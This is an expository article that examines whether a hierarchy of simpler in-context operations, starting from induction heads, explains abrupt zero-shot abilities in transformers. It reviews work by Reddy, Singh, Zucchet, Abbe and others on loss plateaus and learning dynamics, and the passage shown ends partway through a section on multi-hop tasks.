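# Whether a hierarchy of simpler in-context skills explains the sudden appearance of zero-shot abilities in language models

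## The hypothesis and what it claims

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task by using information in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a large model can use a made-up word in a sentence after reading its definition, or translate an English phrase into French after seeing a few other phrases translated. Models develop these abilities while training to predict text, without anyone designing them in, and some have seemed to appear suddenly. Reddy (2024) suggested a possible reason in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, a study of very small networks. Learning a simple operation on the prompt may make it possible to learn a harder one, and then a still harder one, until the model has abilities that seem to have appeared without precursors. We can call this the "cascade hypothesis".

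### Tokens, loss and attention

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that".

In each of a very large number of training steps, the network computes probabilities for the next token of some real text, and an algorithm then changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, billions in a large model) to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The training loss for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a worse prediction has a higher loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.8 if "all" was right and about 2.5 if "that" was right. Averaged over many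 tokens, the loss usually falls smoothly, but sometimes it hardly falls for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then drops quickly.

The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential turns modest differences in logits into large differences in probability. With only two candidates, equal logits give 50% each, a lead of 2 gives the leader 88%, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99%.

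Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Within a layer, some components work on one token's vector at a time, while attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this movement as a head's basic function.

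A head decides where to take information from by a matching procedure. It computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current position and a key vector $k_j$ for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full formula, which in short form reads

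$$a_{i,j} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions and adds it to the current token's vector. So softmax appears twice in a transformer, once at the output and once inside every head. A network with two layers of heads already has softmaxes nested inside one another, a fact on which Reddy's account of sudden learning depends.

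### Learning from the prompt and learning in the weights

The alternative to in-context learning is in-weights learning, in which training stores the answer in the model's weights. For example, a model can complete "The square root of 4 is" with "2" without any other information in the prompt. The two are hard to distinguish on ordinary text, since a model might answer correctly using either one.

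Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task that tests in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. To test in-context learning, they showed four examples each of two characters that were absent from training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The network could find the answer only in the prompt, and guessing between the two labels would succeed half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth character out of the first eight, so the prompt didn't show its label. Guessing would then succeed about once in 1,600 tries. Reddy's experiments use a simplified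 version of this task.

Researchers also use "in-context learning" in a broader sense. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it on ordinary text as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, because a model that uses context well predicts late tokens better than early ones. This measure covers everything a model gets from its context, but it does not isolate any particular skill, as they acknowledged. The cascade hypothesis is about particular skills, or in-context operations, which are single computations on the prompt, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token.

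### How an induction head computes

That copying operation is the best understood of them. Elhage and colleagues found it in small transformers and called the component that performs it an induction head. The operation requires two heads in different layers. For example, in the five-token prompt "dax 7 wug 3 dax", the sensible continuation is "7".

The first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its identity to the current position, so each position holds its own token and a record of the one before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "dax" compares "dax" with these records.

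| Position | Token | Record added in the first layer | Does the record match "dax"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | none | no |
| 2 | 7 | dax | yes |
| 3 | wug | 7 | no |
| 4 | 3 | wug | no |
| 5 | dax | 3 | no |

Position 2 matches, so the induction head puts most of its attention weight there. It copies the token at that position, "7", which raises the logit of "7" as the next token. Reddy counts four operations: attending to the previous token, writing its content into a separate part of the vector (he calls it a buffer), matching the final token against the buffers, and copying the token at the matching position.

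An induction head needs more than one attention layer. In a single layer, the key at position 2 would come only from the token "7" and carry no information about the "dax" before it, so the final "dax" would have nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models did a cruder kind of copying, in which earlier tokens were copied to places where they might plausibly fit. This gives at least one clear case of a simpler and a harder in-context operation.

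An induction head applies a general rule rather than a stored list of word pairs. Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still picked out the right places, even though the statistics of English could not have helped. Olsson and colleagues argued that similar heads in large models also match tokens that are merely alike, such as a word and its translation. If that is right, induction heads are a plausible starting point for more elaborate skills.

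### The text of the proposal

Reddy makes this suggestion in three sentences of his paper's discussion, under the heading "Implications for LLMs". He had found that in one small network, learning a cruder way of using the prompt supported the abrupt formation of an induction head. He calls this an "intrinsic curriculum", meaning that the network learns easier skills before harder ones without anyone arranging the order. He then raises as "an intriguing possibility" that in large language models too, learning simpler in-context operations enables the learning of more complex ones. He writes that a hierarchy of increasingly complex sub-tasks may have a "cascading effect" and "potentially explain the sudden emergence of zero-shot learning abilities ...". Testing the idea, he says, will take "careful mechanistic analysis of minimal networks" that solve complex in-context learning tasks.

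Reddy explicitly presents this as speculation. His networks had two attention layers with one head each, and they trained on a task that a single induction head could solve, so they could show at most one step of the proposed hierarchy. He names no operation above the induction head, does not define "cascading", and warns elsewhere in the discussion that larger models may use different mechanisms. That is acceptable in a closing remark, but anyone who wants to test the idea has to fill in many details first, starting with what two of its words mean.

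### Two meanings of "sudden"

An ability can appear suddenly as a single network trains. Olsson and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and found that in-context learning, by their measure, developed roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a narrow window. It then stayed about constant.

An ability can also appear suddenly as models get bigger, and this sense made "emergence" a familiar word in the field. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute,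 until the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did markedly better. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe this definition as the most used in the academic literature, though researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or come from the way tests are scored.

Each point on a graph of the second kind is a different model at the end of its training, so the graph does not show when or in what order any model learned anything. Reddy's mechanism concerns the course of training in a single network. Using it to explain such a graph requires an extra assumption, for example that small models run out of training or layers before they reach the end of the chain. That may well be true for some abilities. But the first link, the induction head, cannot be what separates small models from large ones, because Olsson and colleagues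 saw induction heads form early in training in models of every size they studied that had more than one layer.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The usual meaning of "zero-shot" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 and tested it in three settings. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained worked examples of the task, typically between 10 and 100. In the one-shot setting it contained one example, and in the zero-shot setting it contained only an instruction in plain language. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

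Reddy uses "zero-shot" differently when he describes an induction head as capable of "zero-shot copying". He means that the head can complete a pair that never occurred in training. In "dax 7 wug 3 dax", the pair "dax 7" may be new to the network, but it appears in the prompt. Brown and colleagues would count that as one worked example and call the task one-shot. They had already warned, in a footnote to the GPT-3 paper, that people used "zero-shot" for any method that leaves the weights unchanged, even with demonstrations in the prompt.

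Reddy's text does not settle which meaning of "zero-shot" he intended in the proposal. In his own sense, a zero-shot ability is an in-context operation applied to new material, so it would not be surprising if it grew out of other in-context operations. In the usual sense, the proposal claims much more, because it would have to account for how skills at using examples turn into skills that need no examples. This stronger claim is the one worth testing, so "zero-shot" has its usual meaning from here on.

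On that reading, even the evidence that zero-shot abilities appear suddenly is weaker than it sounds. Wei and colleagues listed only few-shot abilities for ordinary prompting. Their zero-shot examples are in a separate list of special prompting and training techniques. That list includes step-by-step reasoning without examples, which appeared at GPT-3's full size of 175 billion parameters, and instruction following, which appeared at 68 billion parameters and only after extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. When Brown and colleagues averaged 42 benchmarks, zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size, while few-shot performance rose faster. An average can hide jumps on single tasks, but this one gives no reason to think that zero-shot abilities in general arrive suddenly.

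### Four claims

The hypothesis combines four claims, and any of them could fail without taking all the others with it.

The order claim is that networks learn simpler in-context operations before harder ones. It is the easiest claim to check if copies of a network were saved at intervals during training. The test requires choosing a measure of simplicity in advance, such as the number of layers an operation requires. Otherwise "simpler" comes to mean "learned earlier" and the claim cannot be false. It would count against the claim if a network learned a harder operation before a simpler one, or if the order changed from one training run to the next.

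The order in which a network learns two operations doesn't show that one depends on the other, since it may learn one first merely because that one is more common in its training text. The dependence claim is that having learned the simpler operation causes a network to learn the harder one sooner, or to learn it at all. Only an intervention can establish that. A researcher might remove from the training data whatever teaches the simpler operation, or block the heads that perform it during training, and see what happens to the harder one. If the network still learns the harder operation as early as it otherwise would, or earlier, the claim fails for that pair. Disabling a head in a finished network (ablation) tests only whether the network uses that head now. The network may have needed the head to learn the harder operation even if it no longer uses it.

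The hypothesis also claims that a chain of such dependences produces a sudden rise in ability rather than a series of small steps. Dependence alone does not imply this. Suppose a network must learn five operations in order, and each takes 1,000 training steps. It learns them at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, which are evenly spaced. If each operation instead takes half as long as the one before, the network learns them at about steps 1,000, 1,500, 1,750, 1,875 and 1,940, and the last few look like a single event at a coarse scale. A cascade needs this kind of acceleration to explain a sudden rise. Evenly spaced arrivals, each with a modest gain, would be evidence against the claim.

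A sudden rise on one hard test is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. If the test requires all five operations, the model's score won't improve until it learns the fifth, whether or not learning sped up across the earlier ones. A single operation can also appear abruptly without a chain of earlier operations leading to it, as the induction head does in Reddy's own experiments. The times at which the model learns the intermediate operations are more informative.

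The zero-shot claim is that the abilities models show without examples depend on in-context operations. If any use of information in the prompt counts as such an operation, the claim is trivially true of instruction following, because an instruction is part of the prompt. Brown and colleagues did count following an instruction as in-context learning. The claim is informative only if it is about particular operations, such as the matching and copying of an induction head or something demonstrably built from them. A rival account is that zero-shot abilities come largely from in-weights learning. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, explain a model's answer to "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" by the many questions followed by answers in its training text, along with the many pages about Darwin. If researchers disabled the in-context operations in a trained model and its zero-shot performance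 did not drop, the rival account would be the better one for the finished model. If they prevented a network from ever learning those operations and zero-shot abilities developed anyway, the claim would also fail for the learning process.

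## How one in-context operation appears suddenly

Reddy observed only one step of the cascade, the formation of an induction head, so the conditions that step depended on are important.

### The task and the network

The task keeps Chan and colleagues' format. A prompt normally has 17 entries, made up of eight item-label pairs and then a target item. The items are random vectors of 63 numbers instead of handwritten characters, and items of the same class are noisy copies of one vector. There are 32 labels, and in the version discussed here each prompt has eight different ones. At least one of the paired items belongs to the target's class. The sequence begins at a random place in a window of 65 positions, which favours rules like "look one entry back" over rules about fixed positions.

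To encourage in-context learning, Reddy mixed in lists whose items all came from new classes with random labels. These lists made up 80% of the training data in the run he shows in most detail.

A small three-layer classifier follows the two attention layers. It takes the target's final vector and assigns a probability to each of the 32 labels. The model is trained with plain gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, then moves the weight downhill in proportion to that slope. A weight whose slope is zero does not move, even if a different value would be much better. Much of what follows depends on which slopes are zero at the start of training.

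### The slow phase and the jump

On prompts with new classes, accuracy rises slowly and then jumps to 100%. Before the jump, attention for a typical prompt has no clear pattern in either layer. Afterwards, each entry attends to the previous entry in the first layer, and the target attends to its correct label in the second, as expected of an induction head.

Oddly, accuracy improves even while the attention has little structure. Reddy explains that the network learns to output one of the labels in the prompt without being able to identify the correct one. This context guessing raises accuracy from 1 in 32 (3%) to 1 in 8 (12.5%). To check this explanation, he tracked four quantities through training, averaging each over 1,000 test prompts.

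| Quantity | What it measures | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Context-label accuracy | How often the network names any label from the prompt | Slow phase |
| Label attention | The target's total attention to all the labels, in layer 2 | Slow phase |
| Previous-entry attention | Each entry's attention to the one before it, in layer 1 | Jump |
| Correct-label attention | The target's attention to its correct label, in layer 2 | Jump |

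Reddy aligned six runs with different random starting points at the moment each passed 50% accuracy, and their curves nearly coincided. So the order of events is reliable, but it doesn't establish which step depends on which. Reddy considered three ways the slow phase might lead to the induction head. Context guessing might cause the target to attend to labels, which might then lead to the induction head. Label attention might lead to it without context guessing. Or context guessing might lead to it directly, with label attention as a side effect.

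### A model with three parameters

To tell these apart, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a hand-built version in which only three numbers could change, and kept the classifier. In this version, every entry has its own content and an initially empty buffer, into which the first layer writes. The attention that entry $i$ pays to entry $j$ is

$$q^{(1)}_{ij} \propto e^{\beta_1 \delta_{i-1,j}}, \qquad q^{(2)}_{ij} \propto e^{\alpha\, b_j \cdot c_i + \beta_2 \Delta_{ij}}$$

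in the first and second layers respectively. Here $\delta_{i-1,j}$ is 1 if $j$ comes directly before $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_1$ controls attention to the previous entry. The product $b_j \cdot c_i$ measures how well the buffer of entry $j$ matches the content of entry $i$, so $\alpha$ controls matching. And $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the entries are an odd number of places apart. For the target, that picks out exactly the labels, so $\beta_2$ controls how much the target attends to labels in general.

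This tiny model also jumped abruptly, and sooner than the full network did. Reddy then fixed $\beta_2$ at zero, so that the target could favour labels over items only by matching. The two quantities that rise at the jump developed as before. Label attention is therefore unnecessary, and both explanations that rely on it fail. The remaining parameters, $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$, describe only an induction head. Together with the classifier, they were also enough to reproduce how the full network's learning depended on properties of its data, such as the number of classes.

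Reddy gave the hand-built model a clean buffer and a way of copying into it, both of which the full network has to learn. The experiment shows that label attention isn't needed when a model is given those parts, and the similar dynamics of the two networks make it plausible that the full network doesn't need it either.

### Removing the slow phase

Reddy also removed the advantage of context guessing itself by reducing the total number of labels to eight, so that every prompt contained each label exactly once. Knowing that the answer is in the prompt then doesn't rule out any labels. In his notation, $L$ is the total number of labels and $N$ is the number of pairs in the prompt, so this change sets $L = N$.

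Two of six runs still learned to solve the task from the prompt. The other four improved slowly and settled on a worse solution. The full network likewise learned the in-context solution reliably when $L$ was greater than $N$ but not when they were equal.

So the slow phase helps, but a network can succeed without it. Six runs are too few to estimate how often. Still, the experiment intervenes on training, which is the kind of test the dependence claim needs. Choosing among eight labels should be easier than choosing among 32, so the obvious confound should have reduced failures, yet more of the runs failed.

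### Why the loss falls off a cliff

Reddy explained these results with a formula for the loss, which we can build up one layer at a time.

In the second layer, the target divides its attention among $2N+1$ entries. Suppose that the correct label has an attention score of $y$ and every other entry has a score of 0. By the softmax formula, the correct label gets a share of $e^y/(e^y+2N)$ and each other entry gets $1/(e^y+2N)$. The classifier therefore receives a blend of label vectors in these proportions. (The blend also contains the items, which Reddy leaves out because they carry no useful information here.)

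The score $y$ depends on the first layer, because the correct label matches the target only as far as its buffer contains the item before it. Treating the number of competing entries as $N$, which is roughly the average, gives

$$y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1}+N}$$

The classifier then scores each label by comparing the blend with a stored vector for that label. Let $\xi$ be how much better a stored vector fits its own label than it fits any other. At the start of training, $\xi$ is zero. The correct label leads each wrong label in the prompt by $z$, and leads each label outside the prompt by $z'$:

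$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,\xi$$

These are just differences in attention share multiplied by $\xi$, since a label outside the prompt has no share at all. There are $N-1$ wrong labels in the prompt and $L-N$ outside it. Applying softmax once more and taking minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

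Reddy calls this three nested logits, because $\beta_1$ acts through $y$, which acts through $z$ and $z'$, which set the output.

All three parameters start at zero, so with $L = 32$ and $N = 8$ the initial loss is $\log 32 = 3.47$. Suppose only $\xi$ grows and attention stays uniform, so that $y = 0$. Then $z$ stays at zero, because the classifier can't tell the eight labels in the prompt apart, but $z' = \xi/17$ grows and the 24 other labels become improbable. The loss approaches $\log 8 = 2.08$. This strategy is called context guessing, and uniform attention is enough for it.

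It is also slow to start. The size of the slope for $\xi$ at the beginning is

$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)} = \frac{24}{544} = 0.044$$

The slopes for $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ are exactly zero. Better attention can't lower the loss until the classifier uses what the attention retrieves, so $\alpha$ can't move until $\xi$ has. Filling the buffers can't lower the loss until the target attends to them, so $\beta_1$ can't move until $\alpha$ has. But if $\xi$ alone had reached 10, the slope for $\alpha$ would be 0.060, already steeper than $\xi$'s initial slope.

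From there, the loss can fall very fast. With $\xi$ at 10, it depends on $y$ as follows.

| $y$ | Attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.01 |

The two attention layers also make each other more effective. To bring $y$ to 4, $\alpha$ would have to reach 36 if $\beta_1$ were zero, but only 4.6 if $\beta_1$ were 4. In Reddy's simulations, $\xi$ rises gradually until the loss reaches the edge of what he calls a cliff, and then $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$ grow quickly.

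When $L = N$, the numerator in the slope for $\xi$ is also zero. All three slopes are then zero, and the network starts on a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. Small differences in the starting weights determine which direction the network takes. If $\xi$ and $\alpha$ both become positive, an induction head can form. But near the start only their product matters, so the loss also falls if both become negative. In that case the target attends away from the correct label, and the classifier favours the label with the smallest share. The loss can fall only a little this way, because the share of the correct label can drop only from 6% to zero. Reddy's simulations from two points near the origin split in this way. One reached the in-context solution and the other converged slowly on a worse one, much as in his six runs.

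The formula is a simplified description that Reddy fitted to his observations, and it ignores the randomness of training and the limited size of the vectors. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gave stronger support for part of it. They studied a similar task and a simplified two-layer network whose weights all start at zero, and showed that training can change the network in only 19 independent ways. Three of these make up an induction head, and they correspond to Reddy's $\xi$, $\alpha$ and $\beta_1$. When only those three can change, the output layer provably develops first, then the second attention layer, then the first. The time until the output layer develops grows in proportion to the number of pairs in the prompt, while the time until the head is complete grows with the square of that number.

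These networks first develop a tendency to output the average of everything in the prompt, which is closely related to context guessing. In experiments, Muşat and colleagues also found that the induction head formed slightly sooner when they blocked the other 16 kinds of change, so nothing outside the head's own three parts was helping it form. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this kind of analysis to a much wider class of tasks.

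### The simpler step is mostly in the classifier

This account is a problem for the cascade hypothesis because its simpler step is hardly an in-context operation in the way that an induction head is. The parameter that grows during the slow phase, $\xi$, belongs to the classifier, which is learning which output goes with which label vector. Uniform attention mixes the whole prompt together, and no part of the network looks anything up, matches anything or copies from a particular place. The network's guesses still depend on the prompt, so they count as in-context learning in the broad sense.

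In the preprint, Reddy gave the learning of $\xi$ as an example of "a simpler ICL [in-context learning] strategy" that can speed up a harder one. The published version omits that sentence but still calls the early strategy independent and sub-optimal, which fairly describes the network's behaviour. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later studied a better candidate for a simpler operation, counting single symbols in the prompt, which a network does before it abruptly switches to counting pairs.

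Reddy points out that the slow phase might not matter in large language models, because some of them use weight tying. This means that the model represents a token with the same vector when reading it and when scoring it as an output. That could make $\xi$ positive from the outset and remove the slow phase, though he didn't test this. Even without weight tying, a language model would probably learn which output goes with which token well before it needed an induction head, because nearly every prediction depends on that mapping.

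Reddy's experiment supports a dependence between the parts of one operation, while the cascade hypothesis is about dependence between whole operations, each useful by itself. Extending the result to the hypothesis is an analogy that the experiment doesn't test. The analogy may be a good one, since nothing in the mathematics requires the early part to be a classifier.

### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

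A more direct way to find out how the parts depend on one another is to give a network some of them from the start. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed the output of one part of the circuit at what a perfect version would produce and watched how the rest developed.

Their task was close to Reddy's. Each prompt had two images with random labels drawn from a set of five, followed by a third image from one of the same two classes. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each. It spent a long time on a plateau at 50% accuracy, where it gave equal probability to the two labels in the prompt. The loss on the plateau was $\log 2$, or 0.69, as expected from context guessing. Then the loss dropped sharply and accuracy reached 99.99%.

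For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head in the second layer and divided the circuit into three parts. The first layer attends to the previous entry and copies it forward, the matching part finds the correct label, and the copying part turns that label into an output.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
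| Attention to the previous entry | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Brief plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The jump came from having to learn several parts at once, since no part produced much of a jump when the network had to learn it alone. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is the product of three learned quantities. The more of these the model still has to learn, the longer the plateau lasts. In the simplest version, the model has to make $a \times b \times c$ equal to 1. If all three start at 0.1, the slope for $a$ is about 0.01, because any change in $a$ gets multiplied by $b$ and $c$.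 If $c$ starts at 1 instead, the slope is about 0.1, and if $b$ also starts at 1, it is 0.9.

This gives the cascade hypothesis a plausible mechanism that Reddy didn't spell out. If a harder operation reuses parts of a simpler one, a network that already has the simpler one starts with some of the factors in place. Its plateau should be shorter, and might disappear if only one part is missing.

Two of the results suggest that a network can have a sub-skill without being able to use it. Attending to the previous token is the most natural candidate for a simpler in-context operation inside an induction head, but supplying it from the start made little difference to the shape of the loss curve. It helped only when the first layer also copied information about that token to a place where the second layer could easily read it. Singh and colleagues saw the same problem when they gave a new network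 a trained first layer from another network. The new network learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights, because the second layer has to learn where the first layer stores its results.

Singh and colleagues object that curves like Reddy's four only show correlations, and their experiments provide a good example. Copying seems to improve suddenly in an ordinary training run, but the network learned it smoothly when they supplied everything else. The objection applies to Reddy's curves but not to his other experiments, since fixing $\beta_2$ at zero and setting $L = N$ are both interventions. The two accounts agree more than Singh and colleagues suggest, because Reddy's $\xi$ has much the same function as copying, which they present as the part that earlier work had neglected.

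In a case where $L = N$, with only two labels that both appeared in every prompt, Singh and colleagues sometimes found what they call an anti-induction head, which attends to the wrong label so that the network can subtract it. This resembles the solution in Reddy's formula where $\xi$ and $\alpha$ are both negative.

Finally, the parts respond to different features of the data. More classes made matching slower to learn but didn't affect copying, while more labels made copying slower to learn but didn't affect matching. Either change delayed the jump. So an ability may appear late because one of its parts is hard to learn from the data, rather than because the network lacked some simpler ability.

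### A jump from a single attention pattern

A sudden transition doesn't require an induction head. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) produced one in a model with a single attention layer and nothing resembling a hierarchy of skills. They argue that learning sparse attention, where a model has to focus on very few tokens out of many, starts slowly and then speeds itself up.

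In their task, the model receives $T$ random vectors of $d$ numbers each. The right answer is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector, and the others are irrelevant. The model has to learn both the transformation and to attend to the last vector. At the start it attends equally to all $T$ vectors, so the last one gets only $1/T$ of the attention.

The early course of training comes down to two quantities. Let $w$ be the progress of the weights towards the right transformation, and let $\Delta a$ be the lead in attention score that the relevant vector has over the rest. Near the start,

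$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{B}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

where $B$ is the number of times the relevant vector appears in the prompt. Attention can't improve while $w$ is zero, so the weights have to move first. After that, each quantity speeds up the other. The solution is $w = \sinh(\lambda t)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$. When $\lambda t$ is 0.1, $w$ has reached 0.1 and $\Delta a$ only 0.005. When $\lambda t$ is 1, they have reached 1.18 and 0.54. This is the same sequence as in Reddy's formula, with the output side first and the attention after it, and here it is even clearer that the early part is not a skill at using the prompt.

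The theory predicts that the length of the plateau grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}\,T/B$, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues fitted

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\; T^{0.99}\, B^{-0.99}\, d^{0.49}$$

which is almost exactly that. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the wait, and showing the relevant vector twice halves it. In a standard two-layer transformer, the plateau still followed a power law, but with different exponents (0.80 for $T$ and 1.29 for $d$), so the theory gets the direction of the effects right and not their size.

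In a one-layer transformer, changing the training algorithm from plain gradient descent to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, also shortened the plateau by a factor of up to almost 100 on hard versions of the task. Reddy used plain gradient descent. Developers normally train language models with Adam or something similar, so the long plateaus in his experiments may be partly due to his choice of algorithm.

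Zucchet and colleagues then turned to a task that does need an induction head, in which the model has to complete a pair of tokens from earlier in the prompt. Their four-layer transformer had to learn two sparse attention patterns in different layers. It learned both at the same time, in a single transition. The fitted plateau length was

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

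where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs makes the wait almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two patterns jointly, with each adding to it. That fits well with the proof by Muşat and colleagues that the time grows with the square of the number of pairs.

These results don't rule out a cascade, and Zucchet and colleagues say their account may not explain the jumps that appear with scale. But they show that one attention pattern is enough to produce a plateau and a sudden drop, which removes one of the main reasons for proposing a hierarchy. Prompt length, vocabulary size and repetition all change how long a network stays on a plateau, so a convincing test of the hierarchy has to hold them constant and show that the plateau is shorter when the network has already learned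 a simpler operation.

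## Evidence that easier tasks speed up harder ones

Researchers have tested the claim that harder skills depend on simpler ones on whole tasks, using mathematical proofs and small transformers. Learning easier tasks often makes harder ones much faster to learn, and sometimes a network fails to learn the harder ones without them. But in the one experiment that started from the skill of an induction head, that skill did not significantly help with the other tasks.

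### A staircase of products

The simplest mathematical case doesn't involve prompts at all. Suppose a network receives $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and has to learn a function that depends on only three of them. Nothing tells the network which three. Compare these two functions:

$$f(x) = x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\qquad g(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) argue that gradient descent learns functions like $g$ far faster than functions like $f$, even though $g$ looks harder because it contains $f$ and two more terms. They call functions like $g$ staircases because the extra terms work as steps towards learning $f$.

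With $f$, the answer is +1 half the time whatever $x_1$ is, so $x_1$ alone doesn't help predict it. Neither do any two of the three inputs, so the network has to learn to use all three at once. With $g$, the answer is higher on average when $x_1$ is +1, so giving $x_1$ a little more weight lowers the loss immediately. Once the network uses $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ makes $x_2$ informative, and once it also uses $x_2$, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ makes $x_3$ informative.

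Abbe and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the leap. Put the terms of the function in the order that keeps each addition of new variables as small as possible. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any single term then adds. If every training step uses a fresh example, the number of steps grows roughly as

$$d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\;1)}$$

The table applies this formula, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

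| Function | Leap | Steps if $d = 100$ | Steps if $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

A staircase function with one missing step is still about as easy to learn as a complete one, but a function with no steps is much harder.

In one simulation with $d = 100$ inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a function whose four terms had 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The plateaus lasted roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps. Learning the earlier terms made the later ones feasible, but the network didn't learn each term faster than the last, because the length of each plateau depends on how many new variables the next term adds.

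The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks learning a particular family of functions, using a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time. Their earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), proved that a slightly broader staircase condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

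These results are about in-weights learning, since the same three inputs matter in every example. The easy terms are also part of the same answer as the hard one, so every example gives the network a hint. In a language model's training text, however, easier and harder tasks mostly occur in different places.

### Answering questions that take several steps

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that does use the prompt. In its example, the prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks what day John plays. The prompt links John to quarterback and football to Sunday, but the link from quarterback to football has to come from the model's weights.

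The formal version replaces these links with permutations, which are one-to-one reassignments of $N$ items. Each prompt lists $k$ new permutations, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_k$. Another $k$ permutations, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_k$, stay the same throughout training but never appear in the prompt. Given a starting item $x$, the network has to output

$$f_\pi(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

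That means applying $\pi_1$ to $x$, then $\sigma_1$ to the result, then $\pi_2$, and so on. Each hidden permutation and the prompt permutation that follows it make one hop. A transformer can answer a $k$-hop question with only $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, or five layers for 16 hops, because each layer after the first can join two stretches of hops into one twice as long.

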